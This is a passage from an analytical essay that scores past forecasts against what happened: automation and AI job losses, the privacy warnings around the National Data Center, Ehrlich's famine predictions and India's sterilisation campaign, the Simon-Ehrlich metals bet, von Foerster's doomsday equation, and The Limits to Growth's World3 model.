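Rifkin's predictions with dates were no more accurate. The next recession came in 2001, not 1996. In 2019 the United States still had more than three million secretaries and administrative assistants, and about one worker in seven worldwide was in manufacturing, though not all of them on assembly lines. He was right about telephone operators, who have almost disappeared. He also made a fair point to Harris that the unemployment rate left out millions of men who had stopped looking for work. Among American men aged 25 to 54, participation fell from about 97 per cent in the mid-1960s to 89 per cent in 2019. Overall participation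 rose over the same period because women's participation went from 39 to 57 per cent. Economists disagree about how much of the men's decline machines caused.

### Why the total held while some people lost

When a machine makes something cheaper, people may buy much more of it. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban bank branch from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened over 40 per cent more of them, and the total number of tellers did not fall until later, once customers could bank by phone.

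New kinds of work also appear. David Autor and colleagues compared census lists of job titles and estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 worked in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

But the new jobs often go to different people in different places. The number of people working on American farms fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs in seven years. The commission reported that too many farm workers had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto", and that the unemployment rate was about twice as high for non-white workers as for white workers.

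The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American districts whose industries adopted robots quickly between 1990 and 2007 with districts whose industries did not. One more robot for every thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent. The national loss was small, roughly 400,000 jobs, but it was concentrated in places that made cars and other metal goods. Wiener's warning that computers would eliminate repetitive factory work was therefore partly right, although the change took much longer than he expected and did not cause mass unemployment.

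### White-collar work in 2026

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued, according to a report by two research groups described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers are mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying off staff. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use a lot of AI, but almost unchanged across the whole economy.

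The shortfall depends on the trend line it is measured against, and AI is only one possible reason for it. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) comes closer to isolating AI's effect. It uses payroll records to compare workers in jobs that AI can do with workers in other jobs, allowing for shocks, such as higher interest rates, that should affect both groups at a firm. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs AI can do fell by 16 per cent relative to the others, while experienced workers' employment was stable. The declines were mostly in jobs where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it, and leaving out technology firms did not change the result. Firms may have hired too many junior staff in these jobs before the declines, which could explain them. Young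 graduates' difficulties also began before AI. A Cleveland Federal Reserve study cited by All4Ed (2026) found that the time graduates took to find work had been rising for decades.

The newest figures are mixed. US job openings rose in October 2026, led by finance and professional services (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*), fields where AI might be expected to reduce demand. In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent (Scripps News, 2026, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*). There is reasonable evidence that AI is making it harder for young people to start office careers, but no evidence yet of mass unemployment.

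Employment held up despite the old warnings. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who adds up the jobs that AI could do and presents the total as future unemployment. Rifkin came close to doing this with his figure of 90 million jobs. It is a weaker reason to expect employment to hold up again. People who left farms and factories often found work that required judgement or conversation, which machines could not then provide. If AI becomes able to do new kinds of work as fast as employers create them, new work will not protect people from unemployment as it used to.

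Adoption has also been faster. The commission estimated that in the 1960s a major discovery took about 14 years to reach the market, and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. In a survey cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 46 per cent of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It is too early to judge that prediction, which runs to 2030.

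### The privacy books and the National Data Center

People who lose a job to a machine can often find other work, which limits the damage to total employment, but nothing similar limits how many files governments and companies keep as record-keeping gets cheaper.

The journalist Vance Packard described wiretaps, lie-detector tests for job applicants and the files of credit bureaus in *The Naked Society* (1964). In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), Alan Westin, a professor of public law, developed a theory of privacy, which he defined as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. Paper files had protected privacy by accident, because they were scattered and slow to search, and computers would remove that protection. In *The Assault on Privacy* (1971), the law professor Arthur Miller warned that a computerised dossier could follow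 people through life, including mistakes they had no chance to correct.

In 1965 a committee of social scientists led by the economist Richard Ruggles proposed that the federal government combine its agencies' statistical records in what became known as the National Data Center. Its supporters wanted only statistics, but to combine a person's tax and employment records, the centre would need some way to identify that person, so officials could also use it to look people up. Vance Packard told a House hearing in July 1966 that Big Brother might turn out to be a bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency. In 1968 a House committee recommended against building the centre until its planners could guarantee privacy, and the plan lapsed.

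Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, soon after the Watergate scandal. The act requires federal agencies to disclose what systems of personal records they keep and to let people see and correct their own records. Agencies also need a person's consent to share their records, with many exceptions.

If the predicted harm was a central federal databank with no legal limits, it was averted. Congress took the action the critics had called for, and the hearings connect its decision to their criticism. Some version of the plan would probably have gone ahead otherwise, because it had support in the government's budget office.

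The centre was never built, so the warning that it would make Americans less free was never tested. Denmark set up a computerised register of its whole population in 1968, giving each person a number that links their records across government. Researchers there use the register much as Ruggles hoped to use the centre, and Denmark is still a free country. American officials, however, misused records even without such a centre. In 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former army intelligence officer, revealed that the army was keeping files on civilians' political activities.

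The protection may not last, either. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. Unions had already gone to court, citing the Privacy Act, to keep officials out of particular databases. In June the Supreme Court let a government team see Social Security records while one of these cases continued.

### The files that grew anyway

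The general warning seemed exaggerated at first. In 1972 Westin and Michael Baker published a study of computer databanks for the National Academy of Sciences, and found that most organisations had moved their paper files onto computers but were not yet collecting much more about people.

That changed as storage became cheaper and people began to shop, talk and travel with devices that keep records. The Privacy Act does not cover most private companies. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission examined nine data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, and found that one of them had 3,000 categories of data for nearly every American consumer. In 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress ended that programme in 2015, but agencies can also buy data. A panel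 advising the Director of National Intelligence wrote in 2022 that the data for sale included sensitive facts that governments could once get only by targeting a particular person.

The prediction that computers would lead governments and companies to collect and combine far more personal information therefore came true. It is harder to judge the privacy writers' other fear, that people who knew about the files would become afraid to speak or read freely. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles dropped abruptly after Snowden's disclosures, so some readers probably did become more cautious. But people also publish details about themselves online that the investigators Packard described would have had to hire a detective to find.

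## The Population Bomb and the famines it predicted

The best-known failed warning of the twentieth century was about population growth rather than technology. In *The Population Bomb*, the American biologist Paul Ehrlich (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Critics of later warnings probably cite this failure more often than any other. When a former Anthropic employee said in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) responded with Ehrlich's 1970 prediction that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the next ten years. The case also belongs here because Ehrlich underestimated a technology, the new varieties of wheat and rice that farmers were already planting when his book came out.

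### What Ehrlich and the Paddocks predicted

In 1967, a year before *The Population Bomb*, the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!*, whose title gave the year they expected famine. They thought it was too late to prevent famine in the poor countries, and that the United States would have to choose which of them to feed. They proposed choosing by triage, as in wartime hospitals, where doctors set aside the wounded who would die or survive regardless of treatment and treated the rest. The Paddocks would have sent no food to India or Egypt, which they thought were beyond saving.

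Ehrlich, who studied butterflies at Stanford University, praised the Paddocks' "courage and foresight", according to the encyclopaedia entry *The Population Bomb*. He and his wife Anne drafted his own book from his lecture notes in about three weeks, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. It opens with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve during the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone started, and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". A revised edition in 1971 extended the period in which the famines were predicted to the end of the 1980s.

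These predictions were unconditional. Ehrlich acknowledged that growing more food could save many lives, but he thought that without population control this would only be a "stay of execution". He was more careful later in the book, where he told readers that the three imaginary futures he described were "just possibilities, not predictions". In public he was often less careful, as when he told CBS News in 1970 that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come."

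Some of Ehrlich's critics have made him sound more certain than he was. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, says he predicted without qualification that England would not exist in the year 2000. Ehrlich said that if he were a gambler, he would take even money on it, as quoted in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). England's survival cannot refute a claim of even odds, though it is hard to see what justified those odds.

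### How many people starved

Fewer than 9 million people died in major famines between 1970 and 2022, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which counts famines that killed more than 100,000. In the hundred years before 1970, such famines killed about 130 million. Roughly 30 million of those died in China between 1959 and 1961, during Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward.

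The economist Stephen Devereux estimated that famines killed four to five million people in the 1970s. If Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, his figure was at least 40 to 50 times too high. The world death rate also fell from 13 per thousand people a year in 1965–74 to 10 per thousand in 1985–90, rather than increasing.

Ehrlich pointed out that famines did strike Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa in the 1970s. But war caused most of the decade's famine deaths, and the 1974 famine in Bangladesh fits poorly with his theory that population would outgrow the food supply, because food per person had not dropped significantly. One explanation, described in Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013), is that floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation then pushed prices beyond what the poor could pay.

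Famine is the extreme form of hunger, and far more people go hungry without one. The United Nations estimates that about one person in four did not get enough to eat when Ehrlich wrote. Fifty years later it was about one in ten. Because the world's population had more than doubled, the number of hungry people fell much less, from roughly 900 million to somewhat under 800 million. Famine has also become deadlier again recently. It killed more than a million people between 2020 and 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*, and there has since been famine in Sudan during its civil war.

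### The harvests were already growing

Crookes had been right that nitrogen raises wheat yields, but traditional wheat could use only so much of it. With plenty of fertiliser, the plants grew heavy ears on tall stalks and fell over before the harvest. In Mexico the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug crossed local wheats with a short Japanese type, and by 1962 he had varieties that stayed upright. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released a short rice in 1966.

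India was ready to use them because its government had been expanding farm research since the 1950s, guaranteed farmers a minimum price, and subsidised fertiliser and irrigation, as Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes. In 1966 it bought 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed. The country's best wheat harvest until then had been about 12 million tons. Farmers harvested more than 16 million tons in the spring of 1968 and about 20 million in 1970. William Gaud, the head of the American aid agency, named the change the Green Revolution in March 1968, two months before *The Population Bomb* came out.

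India's average wheat yields took decades to triple, and its rice yields took decades to double, but the country was close to feeding itself within about ten years.

Ehrlich's warning cannot have prevented the famines he predicted, because the seeds, the research stations and the first big harvest all came before his book. Slower population growth, the remedy he wanted, did not prevent them either, since India's population grew from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981.

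Ehrlich's claims about the size and date of the famines "failed". He said the famines would come whatever anyone did, so later efforts to prevent them don't excuse the prediction. His claim about the hazard, that a growing population would outrun its food unless something changed, is closer to "prevented by something else". How much hunger the new crops prevented is uncertain. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that without these crops, people in developing countries would have eaten 13 to 14 per cent fewer calories by 2000. That would have meant much more hunger and probably more deaths, but it would have been far less severe than the collapse Ehrlich described.

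Many well-informed people shared Ehrlich's fears. India had suffered two droughts in a row in the mid-1960s and had lived partly on American grain, and one good harvest after a drought might have been due to the weather. Berg (1975) argued against triage in *Fear of Trying*, a World Bank paper, but still wrote of at least a decade of warning signals about food and population. Even Borlaug, accepting the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, called his success a temporary reprieve and said that population growth still had to slow.

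### Ehrlich's defence

The fullest defence of the book is *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009). It argued that the book's basic message had become even more important and that readers had mistaken the book's imaginary futures for forecasts, though it admitted that these had been far off, especially in their timing. This is a reasonable answer to critics who quote the imaginary futures, but not to those who quote the book's opening, which doesn't caution readers against taking it as a forecast.

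Ehrlich also suggested in 2009 that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. That total covers four decades instead of one, and it includes people, mostly small children, whom long-term malnutrition had left too weak to survive infections. Famine counts leave out most of these deaths. But such deaths were already common before 1968, and Ehrlich had predicted an increase. Death rates among young children fell throughout the period.

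The organisation Ehrlich co-founded, now called Population Connection, has offered another excuse. In *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing*, Nater (2026) blames an "unforeseeable boost in crop yields". The eventual size of the boost was hard to foresee in 1968, but it had already begun, and an American official had given it a name.

Ehrlich continued to believe the disaster would come, only later than he had predicted. At 85, he told Smithsonian magazine that population would fall either because people chose to have far fewer children or because ecosystems could no longer support them, and that he thought the second more likely. He gave no date, so nobody can score that prediction.

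### Sterilisation in India

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency after a court overturned her election. She jailed opponents and censored the press, and her son Sanjay pushed through a campaign of mass sterilisation. To meet quotas, officials and police rounded up men, threatened their jobs, and withheld ration cards and housing permits from those who refused. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) reports that doctors sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977. Many operated in crowded, dirty camps, and a government inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths. Voters removed Gandhi from office in March 1977.

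In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich discussed a proposal to sterilise every Indian man with three or more children, and said that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and offered helicopters and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause". He later denied responsibility for the abuses in India's sterilisation programmes, and Smithsonian magazine notes that he never advocated their brutality. But it is hard to see how anyone could have sterilised tens of millions of unwilling men without brutality.

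The evidence connecting Ehrlich to the sterilisation camps is much weaker than the evidence connecting Carson to the restrictions on DDT. India had had an official family planning programme since 1952 and was paying people to be sterilised before the book came out in 1968. Foreign donors had their own reasons for supporting the programme, and Douglas Ensminger, the Ford Foundation's representative in Delhi, had been there since the early 1950s. Above all, Gandhi had postponed elections and suspended people's right to ask the courts to enforce their fundamental rights. Either elections or the courts might otherwise have stopped her son. Ehrlich did help to make compulsion respectable among people who gave money and advice, including Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, who praised India for tackling its "population problem".

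The Paddocks' advice could have done even more harm. If the United States had followed it, India would have lost its food aid a few years before it could manage without it. A wrong forecast was more dangerous here than in many other warnings because the proposed remedies were starving one country to save others and sterilizing people by force.

### The bet on five metals

Ehrlich's critics often add that he lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon. Simon believed that shortages resolve themselves, because high prices lead people to use less, look for new supplies and invent substitutes. In 1980 he invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and bet on whether their prices would rise. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990, after allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich would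 pay it if they cost less.

All five metals had become cheaper. Tin and tungsten had fallen by more than 60 per cent, copper by about a fifth, and the other two only slightly. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*, the overall real price had fallen by 36 per cent. That drop was worth $360 in 1980 money, or about $570 after ten years of inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

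Simon was lucky that the bet ran from 1980 to 1990. When it ended, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows reported the argument that prices were near a peak in 1980 because an oil shock had made metals more expensive to produce. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 periods, and 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for him.

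This is weaker support for Ehrlich than it seems, because the periods overlap. The one from 1998 to 2008 shares nine of its ten years with the one before, so 99 results contain little more information than ten or eleven separate decades would. The result also depends on the measure. When HumanProgress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, compared the metals' prices with workers' wages instead of with other prices, Simon came out ahead in 54.2 per cent of periods. Wages usually grow faster than prices, which favours him. Comparing metal prices with wages is a sensible way to measure whether people can afford metals, but it is a poor test of whether metals are running out.

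Prices over a longer period support Simon more clearly. Our World in Data found that the metals' real prices had changed little since 1900, although the world now mines about 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Simon was right that rising demand need not make metals scarce, but he would still have had roughly an even chance of losing a ten-year bet on their prices. Metal prices also have little bearing on whether famines occur.

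### The doomsday equation

Eight years before Ehrlich's book, three researchers at the University of Illinois had published a stranger warning about population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday* (1960) gave a date in its full title, Friday 13 November 2026, when the number of people would "approach infinity". They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past populations:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

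Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.8 billion. In 2020 there were 6.87 years left, which gives a population of 27 billion. As the time left approaches zero, the predicted population grows without limit.

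| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

On this curve, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before, whereas exponential growth doubles it at regular intervals. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) describes one explanation, from the economist Michael Kremer. Better technology feeds more people, who then invent more. A population ten times as large therefore improves its technology ten times as fast and adds people a hundred times as fast.

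The curve seemed to predict population well for thirty years. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby reported in *Science* that the world's population was still above it. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s. By 1987 population had to grow about 2.5 per cent a year to keep up with the curve, and it was growing about 1.8 per cent. It was still above the curve only because of its earlier lead, and it fell below in the mid-1990s.

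Von Foerster and his co-authors did not expect an infinite number of people. Their subtitle included the condition "if it grows as it has grown", and the sensible conclusion was that growth had to change. Rocha (2026) notes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population in check. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Two weeks after the paper appeared, Science News left out the condition in its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

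The forecast's condition stopped holding, so it did not fail in the way Ehrlich's did. Women began having fewer children, and the global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). The curve could not have predicted this because it did not account for why people have children. On the predicted date, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reported that many countries were worried about having too few births.

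## The Limits to Growth and its computer model

Four years after Ehrlich predicted famine, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model to give a broader warning. The Club of Rome, an informal group of about seventy industrialists, scientists and officials, had asked how population, industry, food, resources and pollution affect one another. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits "sometime within the next one hundred years". The most probable result would be a sudden and uncontrollable fall in both population and industry. The team also thought people could avoid this by choosing to stop growth, and that starting sooner would improve their chances.

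The Limits to Growth sold millions of copies in about thirty languages. It contained no prediction that the world would collapse by 2000, though many people remember one.

### How World3 works

The team's model, World3, calculates changes from 1900 to 2100 in population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food production, non-renewable resources and long-lived pollution. It treats the world as a single region and combines all fuels and minerals into one resource.

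Feedback loops, chains of causes that lead back to where they started, connect these quantities. Two of these loops drive growth. More people have more children, and factories make machinery for more factories. Other loops limit growth. For example, if population grows faster than the harvest, each person has less food and more people die.

The checks on growth often work slowly. Pollution may take decades to damage health or crops, and families may take a generation or two to have fewer children after incomes rise. Population and industry can therefore grow past the level the planet can support before these checks stop them. The modellers called this overshoot.

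In the "standard run", people go on behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970. At the start of the 1970s, the world has enough resources to last 250 years at the current rate of use. Extracting them takes only 5 per cent of industrial capital until about half of the original stock is gone. After that, miners have to use poorer and less accessible deposits, and by the time 30 per cent of the stock is left, extraction takes half of all capital.

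That leaves too little to replace worn-out machines, so industrial output falls. Farms run short of fertiliser and fuel, and hospitals decline. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, and then hunger and poor health care push up the death rate.

The team tried to prevent the collapse by changing the assumptions. Doubling the resources let industry grow until pollution caused a collapse instead. Adding recycling on a huge scale did not help. When they also cut pollution to a quarter, the simulated world ran short of food. Growth ended without a collapse only when they combined better technology with deliberate limits on population and industry.

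### Scenario or prediction?

Unlike a prediction, a scenario describes only what would happen if certain assumptions held. Meadows and colleagues compared their work to describing the path of a thrown ball. Anyone can predict that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but working out exactly when and where it will land takes much better information. The team deliberately left the vertical scales off their graphs and wrote that the exact timing of events in the standard run was "not meaningful".

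This is a fair defence against critics who treat the graphs as a timetable, but not everything in the book was a thought experiment. *The Limits to Growth* also warned that without a major change in the system, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

The Australian researcher Graham Turner pointed out that the world economy is still growing in 2000 in every published run of the model. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), he found the mistaken belief that the book had predicted collapse by 2000 in journals, textbooks and a United Nations environment report. Some critics had taken this belief from a table of mineral reserves, using the column with the shortest lifetimes and ignoring the one that allowed for new discoveries.

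*The Limits to Growth* warned of "a desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the amount of land needed to feed each person stayed the same. But population growth slowed, and higher yields reduced the amount of land each person needed.

### The reserve arithmetic

The table of reserves began with a simple calculation. In 1970 the world had known copper reserves of 308 million tons, enough for 36 years at the current rate of use. But use was growing, so the copper would run out sooner. The book's formula for the number of years left is

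years left = ln(rs + 1) / r

Here s is the number of years the reserves would last at constant use, r is the yearly growth in use, and ln is the natural logarithm. If use grows continuously at rate r, total use after T years is (e^(rT) − 1)/r times the first year's use. Setting that multiple equal to s and solving for T gives the formula.

For copper, s was 36 and r was 4.6 per cent, or 0.046. Multiplying them gives 1.656, adding 1 gives 2.656, and the natural logarithm of that is 0.977. Dividing by 0.046 gives 21 years. With five times the reserves, s becomes 180 and the answer is 48 years. Five times as much copper lasts only a little more than twice as long, because by then people are using it much faster.

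| Resource | Years left at constant use | Years left with growing use | Years left with growing use and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

The same formula roughly explains the timing of the standard run. If resource use grows by 4 per cent a year, half of a 250-year supply is gone after 45 years, in about 2015. Doubling the supply delays the halfway point by only 15 years.

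The mathematics is correct, but "reserves" means only the deposits that somebody has found and could mine at a profit with current methods, not everything in the ground. Mining companies have little reason to pay for exploration that would only become useful in fifty years, so known reserves usually cover a few decades of demand. When prices rise or methods improve, rock that was not worth mining becomes a reserve.

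*The Limits to Growth* listed known oil reserves of 455 billion barrels, which would last 20 years if use kept growing. The world had burned about that much by the early 1990s, but by then known reserves had grown to roughly 1,000 billion barrels.

Copper reserves have grown too. According to US Geological Survey figures compiled in tas's *Copper Basic Statistics*, twelve leading countries have reserves of about 735 million tonnes and mined 19.6 million in 2025. At that rate their reserves would last 37 years, almost the same as the book's figure for the whole world in 1970, although miners have since extracted more than twice the reserves known then.

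Turner was right that critics should not have ignored the column that assumed five times the reserves, but the dates in that column have been passing too. It gave exhaustion dates of 2025 or earlier for eight of the nineteen resources in the book's table, including copper, gold, oil and zinc. None of the eight has run out, partly because the use of many of them grew more slowly than the table assumed.

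Meadows and colleagues knew the table was too simple. They also built a separate model of chromium that included prices, better mining methods and substitutes, and in that model the metal lasted 125 years instead of 95. Their main claim about resources was that most would be extremely costly in a hundred years. We can't test that until about 2070, though there is little sign of it in metal prices so far. Miners have to work poorer ores, as the book expected. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) lists lower ore grades among the problems at several American copper mines in 2025.

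### Comparing the model with the data

In 2008 Turner compared three of the book's runs with what had happened between 1970 and 2000. The first was the standard run. The second, "comprehensive technology", assumed large improvements in recycling, pollution control, crop yields and birth control. The third, "stabilized world", added limits on growth. Turner had to use substitutes for some of the model's quantities, such as carbon dioxide in the air for pollution, and literacy and electricity use for health and education services.

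The standard run fitted best of the three. By 2000 its industrial output per person was within 15 per cent of the real figure, and its food per person within about 5 per cent. Its population was also very close, but partly by luck, because the model's errors in birth and death rates cancelled out. The resource figures were a weak test, because estimates of how much fuel the Earth originally held varied so widely that all three runs fell within their range.

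Six years later, Turner (2014) extended the comparison to 2010 in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*. He again found that the standard run fitted best, and argued that the early stages of collapse might come within a decade or might already have begun. His figures for industrial output, which mattered most to this argument, stopped in 2007. The University of Melbourne's summary for the public, also titled *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, came close to treating the scenario as a forecast, telling readers that if the world kept following it, they should "expect the early stages of global collapse to start appearing soon".

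Gaya Herrington, then a master's student at Harvard, compared data available in 2019 with a 2004 version of World3 and described her results in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021). The standard run no longer matched the data best. The closest matches were the comprehensive technology run, which ends in a moderate decline, and a run with twice the resources, which ends in a collapse from pollution. She could not tell which of the two the world was following.

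*Recalibration of limits to growth*, published in 2023 by a German team including Nebel and Kling, used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's settings, one at a time, to fit about fifty years of data more closely. This reduced the average error by 18 per cent compared with the standard run. The adjusted model still showed a collapse caused by resource depletion between 2024 and 2030.

Some of the new settings are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force went from 75 per cent to 102 per cent, and the delay before pollution takes effect went from 20 years to more than 110. The size of the original resource stock, which matters most for this kind of collapse, also depended on where the computer's search began. The new settings make the curves fit, but this is only weak evidence that they are realistic. The team cautioned against relying on the date of the peak.

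### Why a good fit proved so little

Herrington noted that for several variables the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020. Until then, a world heading for collapse looks much the same on those variables as one heading for a gentle slowdown.

Turner's comparisons distinguished the standard run from the two others he tested. But those two assumed sweeping reforms in the 1970s that everyone knew had not happened, so the comparisons showed only that the world had carried on much as before. He did not test the standard run against a forecast in which the world carries on as before without collapsing, which is what most of the book's critics expected. Both forecasts include decades of growth, so a good fit during those decades is not evidence for one over the other.

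Turner argued that a seriously flawed model would be unlikely to match so many kinds of data. The match is an achievement for a model built in the early 1970s, and it suggests that World3 describes growth reasonably well. But the collapse it simulates depends on other parts of the model, mainly the steep rise in the cost of extraction once half the resources are gone. The data up to 2010 hardly tested those parts.

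### Criticisms and replies

Many economists objected that World3 left out prices and underestimated invention, the forces that Simon had expected to relieve shortages when he bet against Ehrlich. Turner replied that the model did not need separate prices because its equations already reflected how economies had responded to scarcity in the past. The chromium model also supports World3's defenders, because including prices delayed the point at which chromium ran out but did not prevent it.

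This answers only part of the objection. How people responded to scarcity before 1970 may be a poor guide to how they would respond with technology nobody had then. Turner accepted in 2008 that replacing fossil fuels with renewable energy would be much like having unlimited resources in the model, although he expected other limits to matter in that case. The accuracy of the standard run therefore depends heavily on whether solar and wind power can replace coal, oil and gas in time.

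He also tested what would happen if new methods kept extraction costs low for longer, and the model's collapse came one or two decades later and was steeper. As further support, he pointed out that getting energy out of the ground used about 5 to 10 per cent of the energy produced, close to the model's figure for the share of capital used in extraction. But the model's figure is for the point where half the resource is left, just before its costs climb steeply, so the match doesn't show that real costs will climb.

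Others complained that the modellers had adjusted the settings to get the result. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (Edmonds and Gershenson, 2013) cites a 1976 study which found that the published curves depended on careful tuning of a few sensitive settings. Edmonds and Gershenson thought the model illustrated the modellers' ideas well, but that the modellers had presented it as something more scientific, and critics then attacked it as a failed forecasting tool. They also considered some of the attacks unfair, because the alternatives were no better.

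Turner repeated the 1976 test, which changed three industrial settings by 10 per cent. Collapse still occurred in the model, but later, after industrial output per person had stayed level for decades. This is a good defence of the book's general claim that growth ends in overshoot, but it undermines Turner's suggestion that collapse was imminent. Nobody can use the model to predict when collapse will happen if such small changes can move it by decades.

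Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues argue in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) that nobody could realistically measure the thousands of settings such a model needs. They report that the model's defenders reply that most runs end in collapse whatever the settings. This only partly answers the objection, because all the runs share the same basic design, and any error in how it represents people's response to scarcity would affect every run.

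### What would count for or against the standard run

Industrial output per person is the best quantity to watch, because in the standard run it turns down before the death rate rises or population falls. In *Is global collapse imminent?*, the economist John Quiggin (2015) invited anyone who believed Turner's paper to predict a fall of 5 per cent or more in world industrial output per person in or about 2015, followed by further sharp falls. He promised to admit in 2016 that he had been wrong if this happened.

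The table compares the dates Turner took from the standard run with United Nations figures.

| Quantity | Standard run | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output per person | Falls steeply from about 2015 | Manufacturing output per person rose by about 16% from 2015 to 2023 |
| Death rate | Rises from about 2020 | About 7.5 per thousand people in 2019, nearly 9 in 2021 and 7.6 in 2023 |
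| Population | Falls from about 2030 | About 8.3 billion in late 2026, and still growing |

Quiggin did not have to admit he was wrong. The death rate rose in 2020, and Nebel and colleagues mentioned this among the signs that growth might be ending, but COVID-19 caused the increase and the rate soon fell again.

The standard run's date for the fall in industrial output, as Turner read it, has therefore failed. The later date from Nebel and colleagues will remain untested until 2030. If industrial output per person is higher that year than in 2023, their date will have failed too. A lasting fall of 5 per cent or more would count in its favour, but only if mines and oil fields were also taking a rapidly growing share of the world's capital and the fall was not caused by a war or another pandemic.

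Population is a less useful test. In the standard run, it shrinks because more people die, but the real population could start to shrink because people choose to have fewer children. The United Nations expects growth to continue until the 2080s, so a fall in the 2030s caused by hunger and failing health services would be strong evidence for the model.

*The Limits to Growth* warns that growth on a finite planet will end in a sudden decline unless people change course. That claim is "untested" and may remain so until 2072, the book's own deadline.

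## Nuclear war and nuclear reactors

The best-known warnings of nuclear war had much nearer deadlines than *The Limits to Growth*, and those deadlines have passed. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. But the most famous of these warnings gave odds, so the absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence against it than it may seem.

### Snow's certainty and Russell's odds

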